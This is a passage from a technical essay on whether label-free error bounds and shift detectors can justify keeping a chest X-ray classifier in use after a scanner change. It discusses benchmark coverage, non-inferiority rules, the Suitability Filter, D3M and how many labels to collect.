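| Bound from features | 28.1 | none | 100% | 100% |
| Bound from logits | 15.0 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Bound from logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 7.2 | 75.6% | 41.7% |

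An estimator with no bias toward high or low values would put the error at or above its true value about half the time. The confidence-based methods did so 12% to 30% of the time with ordinary features, so they usually underestimated the error, and the underestimation grew as the true error rose.

The feature-based bound never failed, but it was on average 28 points above the true error. With that gap, the X-ray classifier's 6% error would give a bound of 34%, which is no use to the hospital. Perfect coverage alone doesn't make a bound useful, since a rule that always returned 100% would have it too.

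The logit-based bound was closer to the true error. It failed once in 90 predictions with ordinary features, but in a quarter of cases with domain-adversarial features, which hide the differences a critic needs.

Much of this success comes from the sampling term, which allows for unlucky samples. Without it, coverage with ordinary features drops to 75.6%. In 22 of the 90 predictions, the critic's measured discrepancy was smaller than the measured rise in error, by 7.2 points on average, and the sampling term made up the difference in all but one. On average, the bounds were about 15 points above the true error with the term and only about 5 points above without it, with low predictions offsetting high ones, so the term must have averaged about 10 points. Some target sets had as few as 68 images, for which the term is at least 18 points.

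With 20,000 new images, the hospital's sampling term is only 2.4 points. Larger samples also make the discrepancy less noisy, so part of the 7.2-point shortfall would probably disappear. But if part of the shortfall comes from a real failure of the assumption, more images won't remove that part, and the hospital has far less slack to cover it than the benchmark had.

Once labels arrive, they can sometimes prove that the assumption itself held. This requires the measured target error to be at or below

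source error + discrepancy − √[2(n_S + n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (n_S × n_T)].

For the hospital, with 20,000 images on each side and δ = 0.01, that is 6% + 1% − 3.0% = 4.0%. If the labels showed an error of 6%, the bound would have held, but the assumption would remain unproven. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test, with a much stricter δ, to networks with ordinary features on shifts with at least 500 target images. They proved the assumption in 55.7% of cases using features and 25.7% using logits.

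### How much independent evidence there is

The 90 predictions amount to fewer than 90 separate tests. They appear to cover 30 shifts, each combined with three training methods, and if the critic's assumption holds for a shift under one method, it probably holds under the others. The 30 shifts come from ten collections, and twelve of the shifts come from four collections based on ImageNet, a large archive of labeled photographs.

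One failure in 90 independent tests would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.2%. That limit rises to 14.9% if only the 30 shifts are independent, and to 39% if only the ten collections are. The appropriate figure probably lies between 5.2% and 39%, and even 5.2% is well above the 1% in the theorem. Badea and colleagues allowed for this kind of dependence when they tested their X-ray monitors. They had 60 results, from two models under 30 image conditions, and treated them as 30 independent units.

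Later papers on the bound add little independent evidence, because Mishra and Liu reran it on data that Rosenfeld and Garg had released, as did Marchant and colleagues. Their results were also less favorable. With ordinary features, ODD's tighter logit-based bound held in 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.9% for the original bound, and Marchant and colleagues found more failures than permitted when the permitted failure rate was small. Mishra and Liu did add one collection of online comments. The accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier fell from about 75% to about 65% on the target comments, and both bounds held, the original at 58% and ODD's at 63%.

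A much longer record can have the same weakness. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports tests of a label-free estimator on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all from US census data. Although these tests provide a lot of evidence about census tables, they provide very little about how the estimator would perform on X-rays.

### Which past shifts resemble this one

The published percentages seem to leave out the Camelyon tissue images, the benchmark's only medical collection, so the 98.9% coverage appears to include no medical images. None of the 30 shifts that Mishra and Liu list from the released data come from Camelyon. Including its two hospital shifts would have brought the number of predictions with ordinary features to 96, and one failure in 96 gives a coverage of 99.0%, not 98.9%. Marchant and colleagues did use heart disease records, but to test a shift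 detector.

Researchers have tested other label-free methods on medical data, though as estimates or rankings and not as limits:

- Li and colleagues tested their tool on three classification tasks, one of which used skin-lesion images from seven outside collections. Averaged over the three tasks, its estimates were off by about 3 points for accuracy and 16 for sensitivity. They recommend a small labeled sample when a shift is severe.
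- *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets. The usual way of testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average, while the paper's own method came within 4% on average.
- *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models across three changes of hospital. The ranking agreed well with the true one, with a correlation of up to 0.943, but the best of six models can still exceed a tolerance.

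These results make it plausible that unlabeled medical images carry information about performance, but none of them shows how often an upper limit on error held.

Even a track record from medical cases would raise the reference-class problem, because the success rate depends on which past cases count as similar. The hospital's shift could be classed as a change in images, a change of X-ray equipment, or a change to one particular scanner model. The broadest class has many past cases, most of them unlike this one, and the narrowest may have none.

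*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models that read tissue images, tested whether adjusting the models' confidence on source images improved calibration on target images. The adjustment made calibration worse in 16% of cases between hospitals that shared one definition of the label, and in 61% of cases between datasets with different label definitions. A pooled failure rate would describe neither group. The type of change also matters when the label definition stays the same. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), changes in patient demographics had smaller effects on chest X-ray classifiers than changes of scanner did, but the effects varied more and were harder to predict. A record of valid bounds across scanner changes therefore wouldn't show that a bound will hold when a new referral policy changes the mix of patients.

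An experiment by Rosenfeld and Garg gives some idea of how well a record carries over to an unfamiliar collection. For four confidence-based estimators, they used all but one collection to learn how much to raise each error estimate to reach a chosen coverage, then tested the raised estimates on the remaining collection. With a 90% target, coverage was between 87.8% and 91.1%. With a 99% target, it was only 95.6% to 97.8%, or two to four failures in 90 when the record implied about one. The failures were also large, with average shortfalls of 4 to 15 points. The comparison is rough because there were so few failures, but it suggests that a very low failure rate, which a safety argument needs, is the hardest part of a record to transfer. The collections they left out were also far more similar to the others than a hospital's X-rays would be.

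A record also applies to only one measure of performance. Badea and colleagues tested how well several label-free signals predicted harm from held-out types of image change. The shift in average predicted probability was the best predictor of a rise in the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. For losses in AUROC and F1, its errors were 63% and 74% larger, respectively, than those from guessing the average loss across the other types of change. So a record of valid bounds on total error would not show that a method's conclusions about sensitivity are reliable.

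### Coverage among favorable bounds

Statisticians distinguish a method's behavior over many samples from its result on one. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (2025) uses "valid" only for behavior over many samples and calls a single result correct or incorrect. The hospital has a single result and already knows it is low, so overall coverage is the wrong rate to quote.

Suppose researchers compute bounds for 1,000 shifts and 989 hold, for 98.9% coverage. If 50 of the 1,000 bounds are at or below the tolerance, those 50 could include all 11 failures, which would make 22% of the 50 wrong. Failures tend to be concentrated among these low bounds, because a bound that is too low is more likely to fall below the tolerance. In the 2023 benchmark, the logit-based bounds were 15 points above the true error on average, so few of them can have been 10% or lower. The high coverage comes mostly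 from bounds too high to justify keeping the classifier in use.

Coverage can also understate how well a method serves this purpose. If the bound is 7% and the true error is 8%, the bound has failed, but the hospital would have been right to conclude that the error was within its 10% tolerance.

### Updating on a favorable bound

The hospital needs to know how often a shift is harmful when the bound is favorable. That depends on how common harmful shifts are and how often harmful and benign shifts each produce a favorable bound. "Harmful" here refers only to total error, so the earlier example in which sensitivity fell to 60% would count as benign.

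Suppose 30% of shifts like this one are harmful and 70% of benign shifts produce a favorable bound. Out of 1,000 shifts, 300 are harmful and 700 are benign, and 490 of the benign ones produce a favorable bound. If 5% of the harmful shifts (15) also produce one, the chance of harm after a favorable bound is 15/505, or about 3%. If 25% of them (75) do, the chance is 75/565, or about 13%.

These rates are illustrative. Real ones can't be calculated from published coverage alone, because coverage pools all shifts and the calculation needs separate rates for harmful and benign shifts at the hospital's own tolerance. In the 25% example, coverage could be as high as 92.5%, because only the 75 false reassurances have to be cases where the bound failed. A reader who took the remaining 7.5% as the risk after a favorable bound would underestimate that risk by almost half.

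The difference between 5% and 25% could come from a minority of harmful shifts that a critic cannot detect. Say 31% of harmful shifts are of this kind and pass as often as benign ones do, at 70%, while only 5% of the other harmful shifts pass. The overall rate is then 0.69 × 5% + 0.31 × 70% ≈ 25%. A benchmark of fog, clip art and newer satellite photographs might contain no undetectable shifts, and the critic's record on it would then look excellent.

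The chance of harm after a favorable bound also depends on the starting probability that a shift is harmful. If 25% of harmful shifts pass, that chance is about 4% when one shift in ten is harmful and 26% when half are. A hospital that has just installed a scanner the manufacturer never tested has reason to assume a higher starting probability than one whose alarm followed a routine software update.

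### How a manufacturer could earn a usable record

A manufacturer can measure these rates for its own product by replaying past shifts at its customers' sites, such as new scanners, revised protocols or new referral sources, for which diagnoses have since arrived and can serve as labels. For each shift, it would compute the bound using only the images available at the time, then compare the bound with the error measured from the labels. It should fix the tolerance, the critic's inputs, the inequality and the number of images before anyone looks at those labels.

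The classifier need not have been in use at the site. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* took prediction requests logged by one hospital's system and ran them through models trained at other hospitals, which simulated live use without installing anything. An X-ray manufacturer could do the same with stored images, and so include hospitals that switched the classifier off after an alarm or never bought it.

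The most useful figures to publish are the number of favorable bounds, how many of them proved wrong, and the numbers of harmful and benign shifts. Unlike a coverage percentage alone, counts broken down by type of change would let a hospital choose its own reference class.

If none of m independent favorable bounds is wrong, the failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/m), with confidence 1 − δ. A manufacturer therefore needs 59 favorable bounds without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are wrong. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same formula to put an exact limit on a classifier's error rate among the images that pass a confidence check. It required 171 error-free images for the same 5% because it divides its failure probability among 315 candidate tests. A manufacturer that replays many versions of its bound and publishes the best one would have to make a similar correction.

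Measuring how often harmful shifts produce a favorable bound is harder, because the manufacturer needs a sample of harmful shifts. If it finds ten and none produced a favorable bound, the rate could still be as high as 26%, so the 25% in the example above remains possible. To show that the rate is at most 5%, the manufacturer would need 59 harmful shifts, none with a favorable bound. If 30% of shifts are harmful, it would have to replay about 200 shifts to find that many, and more if many of them involve the same scanner model.

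Simulated shifts could fill part of the gap. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, performance changes on artificially altered chest X-rays correlated at 0.93 with those on real shifted images. But a simulation covers only the changes someone thought to simulate, so the manufacturer should report simulated results separately.

The sites that supply the replays may not be typical either. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, which found that only 61% checked accuracy locally. Well-resourced health systems did so more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. A record built from hospitals with good follow-up data would therefore provide the least evidence about the hospitals least able to check the classifier themselves.

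Missing diagnoses can also make a wrong bound look right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which a patient has a label only if a doctor ordered the relevant laboratory test. When both this selection and covariate shift were present, methods that corrected for only one of them could misstate performance. Chest X-rays have a similar problem, because a patient whom the classifier clears is less likely to get the scan that would reveal a missed disease. Suppose the true error after a change was 11%, or 2,200 wrong answers on 20,000 images, and 550 of those were missed cases that nobody followed up. The error measured in the replay would be about 8.3%, and any bound between those two figures would wrongly count as valid. Replays are more trustworthy at sites where radiologists read every film regardless of the classifier's answer, or where a disease registry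 records later diagnoses.

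## Writing a one-sided acceptance rule

Even a manufacturer with a long record of valid bounds has to decide which results count as acceptable performance. If it decides after seeing the results, it can nearly always find an interpretation that justifies keeping the classifier in use. It also has to decide what to do when the data are inconclusive, as they usually are soon after an alarm.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

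A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if there is strong enough evidence against it. In many performance tests, the null hypothesis is that the classifier is no worse than before. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, even when the classifier is failing, so the operator may report "no significant deterioration."

Suppose the hospital labels 100 images from the new scanner and finds nine errors. At its old error rate of 6%, the classifier would make nine or more errors in about 15% of such samples, so an ordinary test at the 5% level finds no significant deterioration. But the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 4.2% to 16.4%, so the sample doesn't show that the error rate is within the 10% tolerance.

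A non-inferiority test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It starts from the claim that performance has fallen by more than a set amount, called the margin, and the operator needs enough evidence to reject that claim. The hospital's classifier started at 6% error and up to 10% is acceptable, so the margin is 4 points. With nine errors in 100, the error rate could be as high as 16.4%, so the hospital can't reject the claim and has no grounds for clearing the classifier.

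The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the hospital labels 2,000 images and finds 160 errors, or 8%, an ordinary test shows a clear deterioration. But the classifier still passes the non-inferiority test, because the upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 9.3%, which is below the maximum the hospital had agreed to accept.

A label-free error bound already fits this form. The hospital starts from the claim that the error is above 10% and rejects it only if the bound is 10% or lower. If the assumption about the critic holds and the bound has a failure probability of 1%, a classifier whose error exceeds 10% passes at most 1% of the time. The classifier passes with the 9.4% bound from 20,000 images but not with the 11.0% bound from 2,000 images. Reversing the null hypothesis therefore protects patients when the sample is small, but not when the assumption about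 the critic is false.

### Fixing the margin in advance

Drug regulators have used such tests for decades. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the old one. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a margin M, which the researchers specify in advance. They conclude non-inferiority only if the 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is lies entirely below M. A drug that is worse by exactly M passes 2.5% of the time. In one of the guidance's hypothetical trials, the two drugs perform equally well, but the new one fails because the interval extends past M.

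The FDA distinguishes between M1, the old drug's entire benefit over placebo, and M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit. One trial compared reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, with an older drug, streptokinase. Pooled trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points. M1 was the lower confidence limit of that estimate, 2.1 points. M2 was 1.05 points, based on the clinical judgment that a new drug must keep at least half of M1. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality that large relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

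At the hospital, M1 corresponds to the loss at which the classifier is no better than whatever would replace it. If the classifier reads films alone, and the radiologists who would take over err on 9% of them, a tolerance of 10% would let the hospital keep a classifier that does worse than the radiologists. M2 is the loss clinicians are willing to defend. At 400 images a day, a margin of 4 points allows 16 more errors a day.

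The 2025 consultation draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* strongly discourages setting or changing a margin once trial data are available, because a company can hardly prove that the data didn't influence the choice. It also rejects choosing a margin because a trial of feasible size could meet it. A company that can't run a large enough trial should admit that it can't demonstrate the claim. The hospital would be similarly tempted to raise its tolerance after five days, when the bound is 11.0%. A tolerance of 12% would make the bound favorable, but it would also permit 48 errors a day, twice as many as the classifier made before.

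These documents are only precedents, since they concern medicines, and the FDA's guidance is nonbinding and leaves out trials of a drug's safety. But drug trials, like label-free bounds, have the weakness that their conclusions depend on something the study doesn't measure. If the old drug didn't work in the trial's patients, a new drug that matched it could be useless too. Researchers have to assume that the old drug's effect carried over from earlier trials, and the FDA calls the uncertainty about this "largely unquantifiable." The hospital likewise has to assume that what it learned from source data about the classifier's errors carries over to the new scanner.

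The European Medicines Agency expects a stricter margin when researchers can foresee that the old effect won't fully carry over. By analogy, the hospital could require a bound of 8% instead of 10%, although no formula gives the size of the reduction. Careless work also makes acceptance more likely in both settings, because poor measurement and follow-up can make two drugs look more alike than they are, and a half-trained critic produces a lower error bound.

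### How the Suitability Filter reaches a decision

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) built a non-inferiority test that needs no target labels. It starts with 12 signals computed from the classifier's output for an image. These include the highest class probability, the gap between the two highest scores, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

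A second, much simpler model, a logistic regression, then learns how these signals relate to correctness. The developer trains it on labeled source cases set aside for this purpose. For each new image, it estimates the probability, p, that the classifier's answer is right. The average of p over a set of images estimates the classifier's accuracy on that set.

The last step compares the average on source test data with the average on target data, using a one-sided Welch's t-test. This test compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally. With m for the margin, s for the standard deviation of p and n for the number of images,

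t = (target average + m − source average) / √(s²_target / n_target + s²_source / n_source).

At the 5% level, the filter returns SUITABLE when t exceeds about 1.64 in large samples. Suppose the average estimated accuracy is 94% on the hospital's 20,000 source images and 92% on 2,000 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. With a margin of 4 points, t is about 5.7, and the filter returns SUITABLE. With only 100 new images, t is about 1.3, and it returns INCONCLUSIVE. The filter has no output for "unsuitable" because a low t can mean either that the classifier has become worse or that there are too few images.

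Pouget and colleagues ran their largest test on FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite photographs from different years and regions, which a classifier sorts into 62 kinds of building and land use. They set the margin to zero, so the filter should have returned SUITABLE only if accuracy hadn't fallen at all. Accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never returned SUITABLE in those cases.

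The filter did make mistakes when accuracy fell by less. The table gives the false-clearance rate, the share of cases with any drop in accuracy for which the filter returned SUITABLE at the 5% level. CivilComments has no separate data from new conditions.

| Dataset | Task | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-WILDS | Land use in satellite images | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1-WILDS | Genetic treatments in cell images | 0.0% | 3.1% |
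| CivilComments-WILDS | Toxic online comments | 0.2% | |

All the averages are below 5%, but they come from only three networks per dataset, and the 3.1% has an uncertainty of plus or minus 8.8 points. The evidence for the satellite result is also weaker than it looks from the number of experiments, because Pouget and colleagues used each of their 46 sets of target images 630 times, with different networks and different splits of the source data. Just over 13 sets could supply 8,400 experiments, and some sets overlap, since the images from 2016 include those from Europe in 2016.

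The perfect result also applies to losses at least 3 points beyond the margin. For the hospital, whose margin is 4 points, that would mean a loss of more than 7 points, or an error above 13%. Even that threshold may be optimistic, because the filter overestimates accuracy more as accuracy falls. When Pouget and colleagues used a margin of 5 points on satellite images from new conditions, this overestimation raised the false-clearance rate.

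The choice of signals matters even more. The filter wrongly cleared 81% of the cases with a loss under new conditions when its only signal was the standard deviation of the raw class scores, and 0.8% when its only signal was one called energy. Both versions used the same test at the 5% level.

### The correction that takes labels

A 5% test can be wrong 81% of the time because the 5% applies to estimated accuracies. The test controls the risk that the average of p looks acceptable by luck, but it doesn't check whether p is right. For a guarantee about true accuracy, Pouget and colleagues need the calibration error c, which is the average of p minus the true accuracy. A positive c means that the estimate is too high. They prove that the 5% limit then holds for true accuracy if the operator replaces the margin m with

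m′ = m + c_source − c_target.

Suppose the hospital chooses a margin of 3 points, and p is accurate on the source data but overestimates accuracy on the new scanner by 4 points. The adjusted margin is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 point, so the estimated accuracy on the new scanner must be at least 1 point higher than on the source data. If the source accuracy is 94%, the filter can return SUITABLE only if the evidence supports an estimate above 95% on the new scanner. An estimate of 95% corresponds to a true accuracy of 91%, which is 3 points below the source accuracy.

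The sign is easy to get wrong because the paper's definition of calibration error has the opposite sign from the lemma behind this formula. An operator who followed the definition would get a margin of 3 + 4 = 7 points. The filter could then accept a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 87% and a true accuracy of 83%, a loss of 11 points.

The hospital can measure c_source, but c_target depends on the true accuracy on the new scanner, which can't be measured without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the developer periodically label a small sample from the user's data. They didn't make this correction in their own experiments, because such labels may be unavailable or unrepresentative. Their false-clearance rates were therefore measured without the step that the filter's guarantee requires. They also measured the error of the estimates in 6,300 of the satellite experiments and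 found that the estimates were often too high on user data.

If the hospital knows c_target, it hardly needs the filter, because it can subtract c_target from the average of p to get the true accuracy. It could also estimate accuracy directly from the labels used to estimate c_target, although the unlabeled images can make that estimate somewhat more precise. But if the hospital labels only 200 images, its estimate of c_target has a standard error of up to about 2 points, half of its 4-point margin, and the formula ignores this uncertainty.

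Without the correction, collecting more images can make a wrong clearance more likely. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, a larger loss than the hospital's 4-point margin allows, but the classifier's confidence doesn't change. The average of p then stays at 94%. With 20 new images, t is typically about 1.2 and the filter returns INCONCLUSIVE. With 2,000, t is about 11 and the filter returns SUITABLE almost every time.

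Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shifts, and say that it doesn't address changes in how common each class is. The filter tests average accuracy, and they exclude safety-critical uses where each individual case matters. That exclusion covers an X-ray classifier that signs off films by itself.

### When a harm detector stays silent

Some monitors are designed to raise an alarm only on harmful shifts, and an operator may want to treat the absence of an alarm as permission to keep using the classifier. One is D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It measures how much models that fit the source data can disagree on a new batch of inputs.

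D3M replaces the classifier's last layer with a probability distribution over possible last layers. For each batch of inputs, it draws 5,000 sets of answers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's answers. It does this for 1,000 batches of source inputs to establish a normal range. After release, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest disagreement rate falls in the top 10% of that range, or whatever share α the operator has chosen.

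D3M's null hypothesis is that the new inputs cause no more disagreement than source inputs do. The share α therefore limits how often D3M raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a harmful shift. With α at 10%, D3M raises an alarm on about one in ten batches when nothing has changed. The table gives detection rates for two shifts that lower accuracy: a change of hospital in the Camelyon17 tissue images and a change of hospital in heart disease records.

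| Cases in the batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |

With 20 heart patients, D3M raises no alarm on 75% of harmful batches and about 90% of unchanged ones. If the operator thought harm and no harm equally likely beforehand, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of harm only from 50% to about 45%. With 50 tissue images, it would lower that probability to about 1%. The X-ray hospital can't tell which of these two cases its own shift resembles.

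The published rates also benefit from tuning on the harmful shift being tested, which a hospital can't do for a shift it hasn't yet seen. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings separately for each dataset and batch size, partly by how well those settings detected the shift. They then counted only runs in which false alarms stayed below 10%, a limit that a hospital can check on source data.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on their model of 14-day mortality, using records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. When they trained the model on older records and ran it on later ones, its performance barely changed and D3M rarely fired. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the strongest competing methods. But that shift was drastic, since 7.8% of the oldest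 group died within 14 days, compared with 0.8% of the youngest. This result doesn't show that D3M would catch a 5-point loss after a scanner replacement.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct labeling rule stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new disease definition. Even under that assumption, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can miss some harmful shifts however many inputs it receives. This happens when the models that fit the source data can disagree with the classifier at least as much on source inputs as on target inputs. D3M then detects the harmful shift only about as often as it raises false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety.

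The FDA notes that since 1985 its regulations have asked for an assessment of whether a drug trial meant to show similarity could have detected a difference. An operator who wants to cite the lack of an alarm as evidence should meet the same standard by naming a loss, such as 4 points, and showing that the monitor nearly always fires when a shift causes a loss that large. This requires a record of harmful shifts, which is the hardest kind of record to collect.

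### What the rule has to fix

A usable rule specifies five things before any alarm. For total error, the hospital's rule might read as follows.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Error on all images that the classifier reads from the new scanner |
| Tolerance | 10% |
| Failure probability | 1%, using Hoeffding's inequality |
| Data window | The first 8,000 images after the critic's training images, or 20 days |
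| Number of looks | One, at the end of the window |

The sampling term for 8,000 images is about 2.7 points. With a source error of 6%, the hospital therefore knows in advance that it will accept the result only if the critic's discrepancy is at most about 1.3 points, so nobody has to interpret the result afterward.

A classifier can have a low total error and still miss a large share of disease cases, so the hospital also needs a test for sensitivity, and perhaps others for subgroups. If it clears the classifier only when every test passes, each test can keep the full 1% failure probability. The hospital then wrongly clears the classifier only if the classifier passes a test it should fail, which happens at most 1% of the time if that test's assumptions hold. The hospital has to divide the 1% among the tests if passing any one of them is enough for clearance, or if it wants to claim that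 all the bounds hold at once.

The data window determines which patients the result describes. If 40% of the images in the window come from the old scanner, with 6% error, and 60% from the new one, with 12%, the average error is 9.6%. The classifier would pass even if its error were measured perfectly, although its error on images from the new scanner is over the tolerance. If staff drop blurred images as unreadable after the window closes, they may also remove the cases in which the new scanner causes errors. The rule should therefore count every image that the classifier reads, or name the exclusions beforehand.

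Repeated looks raise the chance of a wrong clearance. If the hospital tested a separate batch each week at the 5% level, a classifier just over the tolerance would have up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten weeks. To keep the total chance at 1% over ten looks, the hospital can allow 0.1% for each. In the running example, it could check after every 2,000 images, up to 20,000. If the discrepancy stayed at 1 point, the bound would first become favorable at the ninth look, after 45 days. A single look fixed in advance needs only 5,240 images, or about 13 days. But if the discrepancy at that look were slightly above 1 point, the classifier would not pass and the hospital could not check again.

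Pouget and colleagues mention a less wasteful schedule, the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. However, an operator shouldn't use the formula printed in their paper, because it allows the full 5% at the last look, so any chance of a wrong clearance at an earlier look takes the total above 5%. For continuous monitoring, they suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of clearances that are wrong. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any wrong clearance. With a 5% limit on that share, a manufacturer that clears 200 shifts should expect up to ten wrong clearances, even if every assumption holds.

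Reanalyzing the same images, for example with a sharper inequality, counts as another look if it could lower the bound. If the hospital always keeps the highest discrepancy it finds, the rule can allow any number of searches for a stronger critic, because these searches cannot lower the bound.

Since the hospital can't foresee every change, the rule may have separate branches for a new scanner, a new referral policy and a new disease definition. The disease-definition branch would exclude any label-free bound. The hospital needs to date the rule, and nobody should edit it once the alarm has fired.

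The rule also has to include the provision that an unfavorable bound leaves the presumption of harm in place but doesn't prove harm. To prove that the error exceeds 10%, the hospital would need a lower limit above 10%, and the method supplies only an upper limit. In Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark, the bound exceeded the true error by an average of 15 points. With that gap, a classifier whose error was still 6% would get a bound of 21%. If the hospital took every unfavorable bound as proof of harm, it would withdraw many classifiers that still work.

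### Whether label-free evidence may close a case

Under a stricter rule, a high error bound or an alarm from D3M could lead the hospital to collect labels sooner, but a favorable label-free result could not cancel the labeling.

The main argument for this rule is that wrongly closing a harmful case is harder to correct than wrongly escalating a harmless one. If the hospital escalates a harmless shift, it pays for some unnecessary labels but learns of the mistake from them. Closing a harmful case ends the labeling that would have revealed the mistake, so the error can last until the next alarm. That alarm may never come, because the new scanner's images soon become the normal ones.

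Developers of label-free methods often propose uses that fit the stricter rule. Leest and colleagues present their tests as support for monitoring and for deciding which data faults to repair first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alerts for review by a governance committee, which could then order a deeper audit. The Suitability Filter goes further, because its SUITABLE output is meant to support a decision to use the classifier.

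The obvious objection is the labeling workload. A weekly test that produces 2.6 false alarms a year at one hospital produces 1,300 a year for a manufacturer with 500 customers. If every alarm required labels, radiologists would spend much of their labeling time on shifts that never happened, and real shifts might wait longer. The manufacturer can reduce this burden without closing any case by using label-free results to decide which hospitals to label first.

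A better objection is that some label-free evidence does settle the matter. If a software update triggers the alarm, the hospital can run the same stored images through the old and new versions. If the classifier gives the same answer for every image, its error on those images can't have changed, whatever the correct labels are. The earlier comparison of patients with images from both scanners is similar. Both arguments rely on facts the hospital can establish without labels, such as that a patient has the same disease whichever scanner is used. A favorable bound relies on the assumption about the critic, which the hospital can't establish without labels.

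The stricter rule therefore goes too far if it covers all label-free evidence, but it is a sound default for bounds and confidence-based tests. The argument for it is strongest when the classifier clears patients by itself. If a radiologist reads every film, a manufacturer with a good record of favorable bounds could reasonably close a case provisionally, because the radiologists' reports will soon show whether that was a mistake.

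An operator that adopts the stricter rule should also change its tools. A bound is deliberately high, so if the hospital escalated every unfavorable one, it would escalate nearly every shift and learn little about which shifts are urgent. An estimate without the sampling term, or a detector that works on small batches, ranks cases better. These tools underestimate harm too often to be used for clearing a classifier, but if labels will be collected anyway, an underestimate only delays them.

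## When to require labels, which cases and how many

If a favorable bound isn't enough to justify keeping the classifier in use, the hospital has to get correct labels for some of the new scanner's images. A random sample of accurate labels measures the classifier's error directly, without any assumption about a critic. But labeling takes radiologists' time, so an operator with many alarms needs to know which alarms require labels and how few labels are enough.

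### When a favorable bound is not enough

An operator should collect labels after any change that could alter the relation between image and diagnosis, such as a new guideline or a scanner that processes images differently, and after any alarm that nobody can explain. Requiring labels whenever the relation may have changed would be unworkable, because nobody can rule out a concept shift from the images alone, so the rule would cover every alarm.

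Labels are also necessary if the operator has promised something the bound doesn't cover, such as the hospital's minimum sensitivity. Almost every diagnostic product comes with such a promise, so a bound on total error isn't enough to close most shift alarms in medicine.

The manufacturer's training method can also be a reason to require labels. The bound computed from logits fails far more often on networks trained to make source and target data look alike than on ordinary networks, so a hospital that can't find out how its network was trained should collect labels.

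A lack of experience with similar shifts is a weaker reason to require labels, because it isn't evidence against this particular bound. But without a record of how such bounds performed in past shifts, nobody knows how often a favorable bound is wrong, and few manufacturers are likely to have a long enough record. Labels collected for this reason add to that record, so the requirement can eventually lapse.

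The last two considerations, the severity of the harm and the work of labeling, should be weighed against each other. Suppose that after a favorable bound there is still a 5% chance that sensitivity has fallen to 60%. The classifier would then miss 9.6 more cases a day than before, or about 3,500 a year if nobody noticed. With a 5% chance of that happening, the expected number of additional missed cases is 175. At three minutes per film, labeling 1,040 films takes 52 hours. Even if the chance of such a drop were only 0.5%, the hospital would be weighing 52 hours of reading against about 18 missed cases. If the classifier only reorders a queue that radiologists read in full, the harm is much smaller, but their reports also provide labels with almost no extra work, so there is little reason to rely on an assumption that the hospital could check.

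In some cases, a favorable bound could still justify keeping a classifier in use without requiring labels. One example is software that sorts an old archive of scans by body part, if the only promise about its performance concerns total error, the network is an ordinary one, the manufacturer has a long record, and a misfiled scan does little harm.

For riskier products, the bound can help decide which alarms to investigate first. The manufacturer with 500 customers would get about 25 false alarms a week, and labeling 1,040 films for each would take 26,000 labels. If its readers can label 5,200 films a week, it can investigate five sites. It makes sense to start with sites where the bound or another label-free estimate is worst and the classifier works with the least supervision. The manufacturer should still choose one of the five at random, because some harmful shifts don't raise the bound,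 and if it only labels sites with high bounds, it never learns how often the low ones are wrong.

### How many labels

The non-inferiority test from the previous section presumes that the error is at least 10% and asks the labels to reject that. Its size depends on two risks. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of passing a classifier that is exactly at the limit. It also wants 80% power, meaning that a classifier that still performs as it did on the source data should pass 80% of the time. With p₀ for the limit and p₁ for the true rate, the usual approximation for the number of labels is

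n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points that cut off the top 5% and 20% of a normal curve. For an error limit of 10% and a true error of 6%, n is about 300. For sensitivity, the limit is a miss rate of 20% and the true miss rate is 10%, so n is about 83. Only diseased patients count toward the 83, and at a prevalence of 8%, finding them takes about 1,040 random images.

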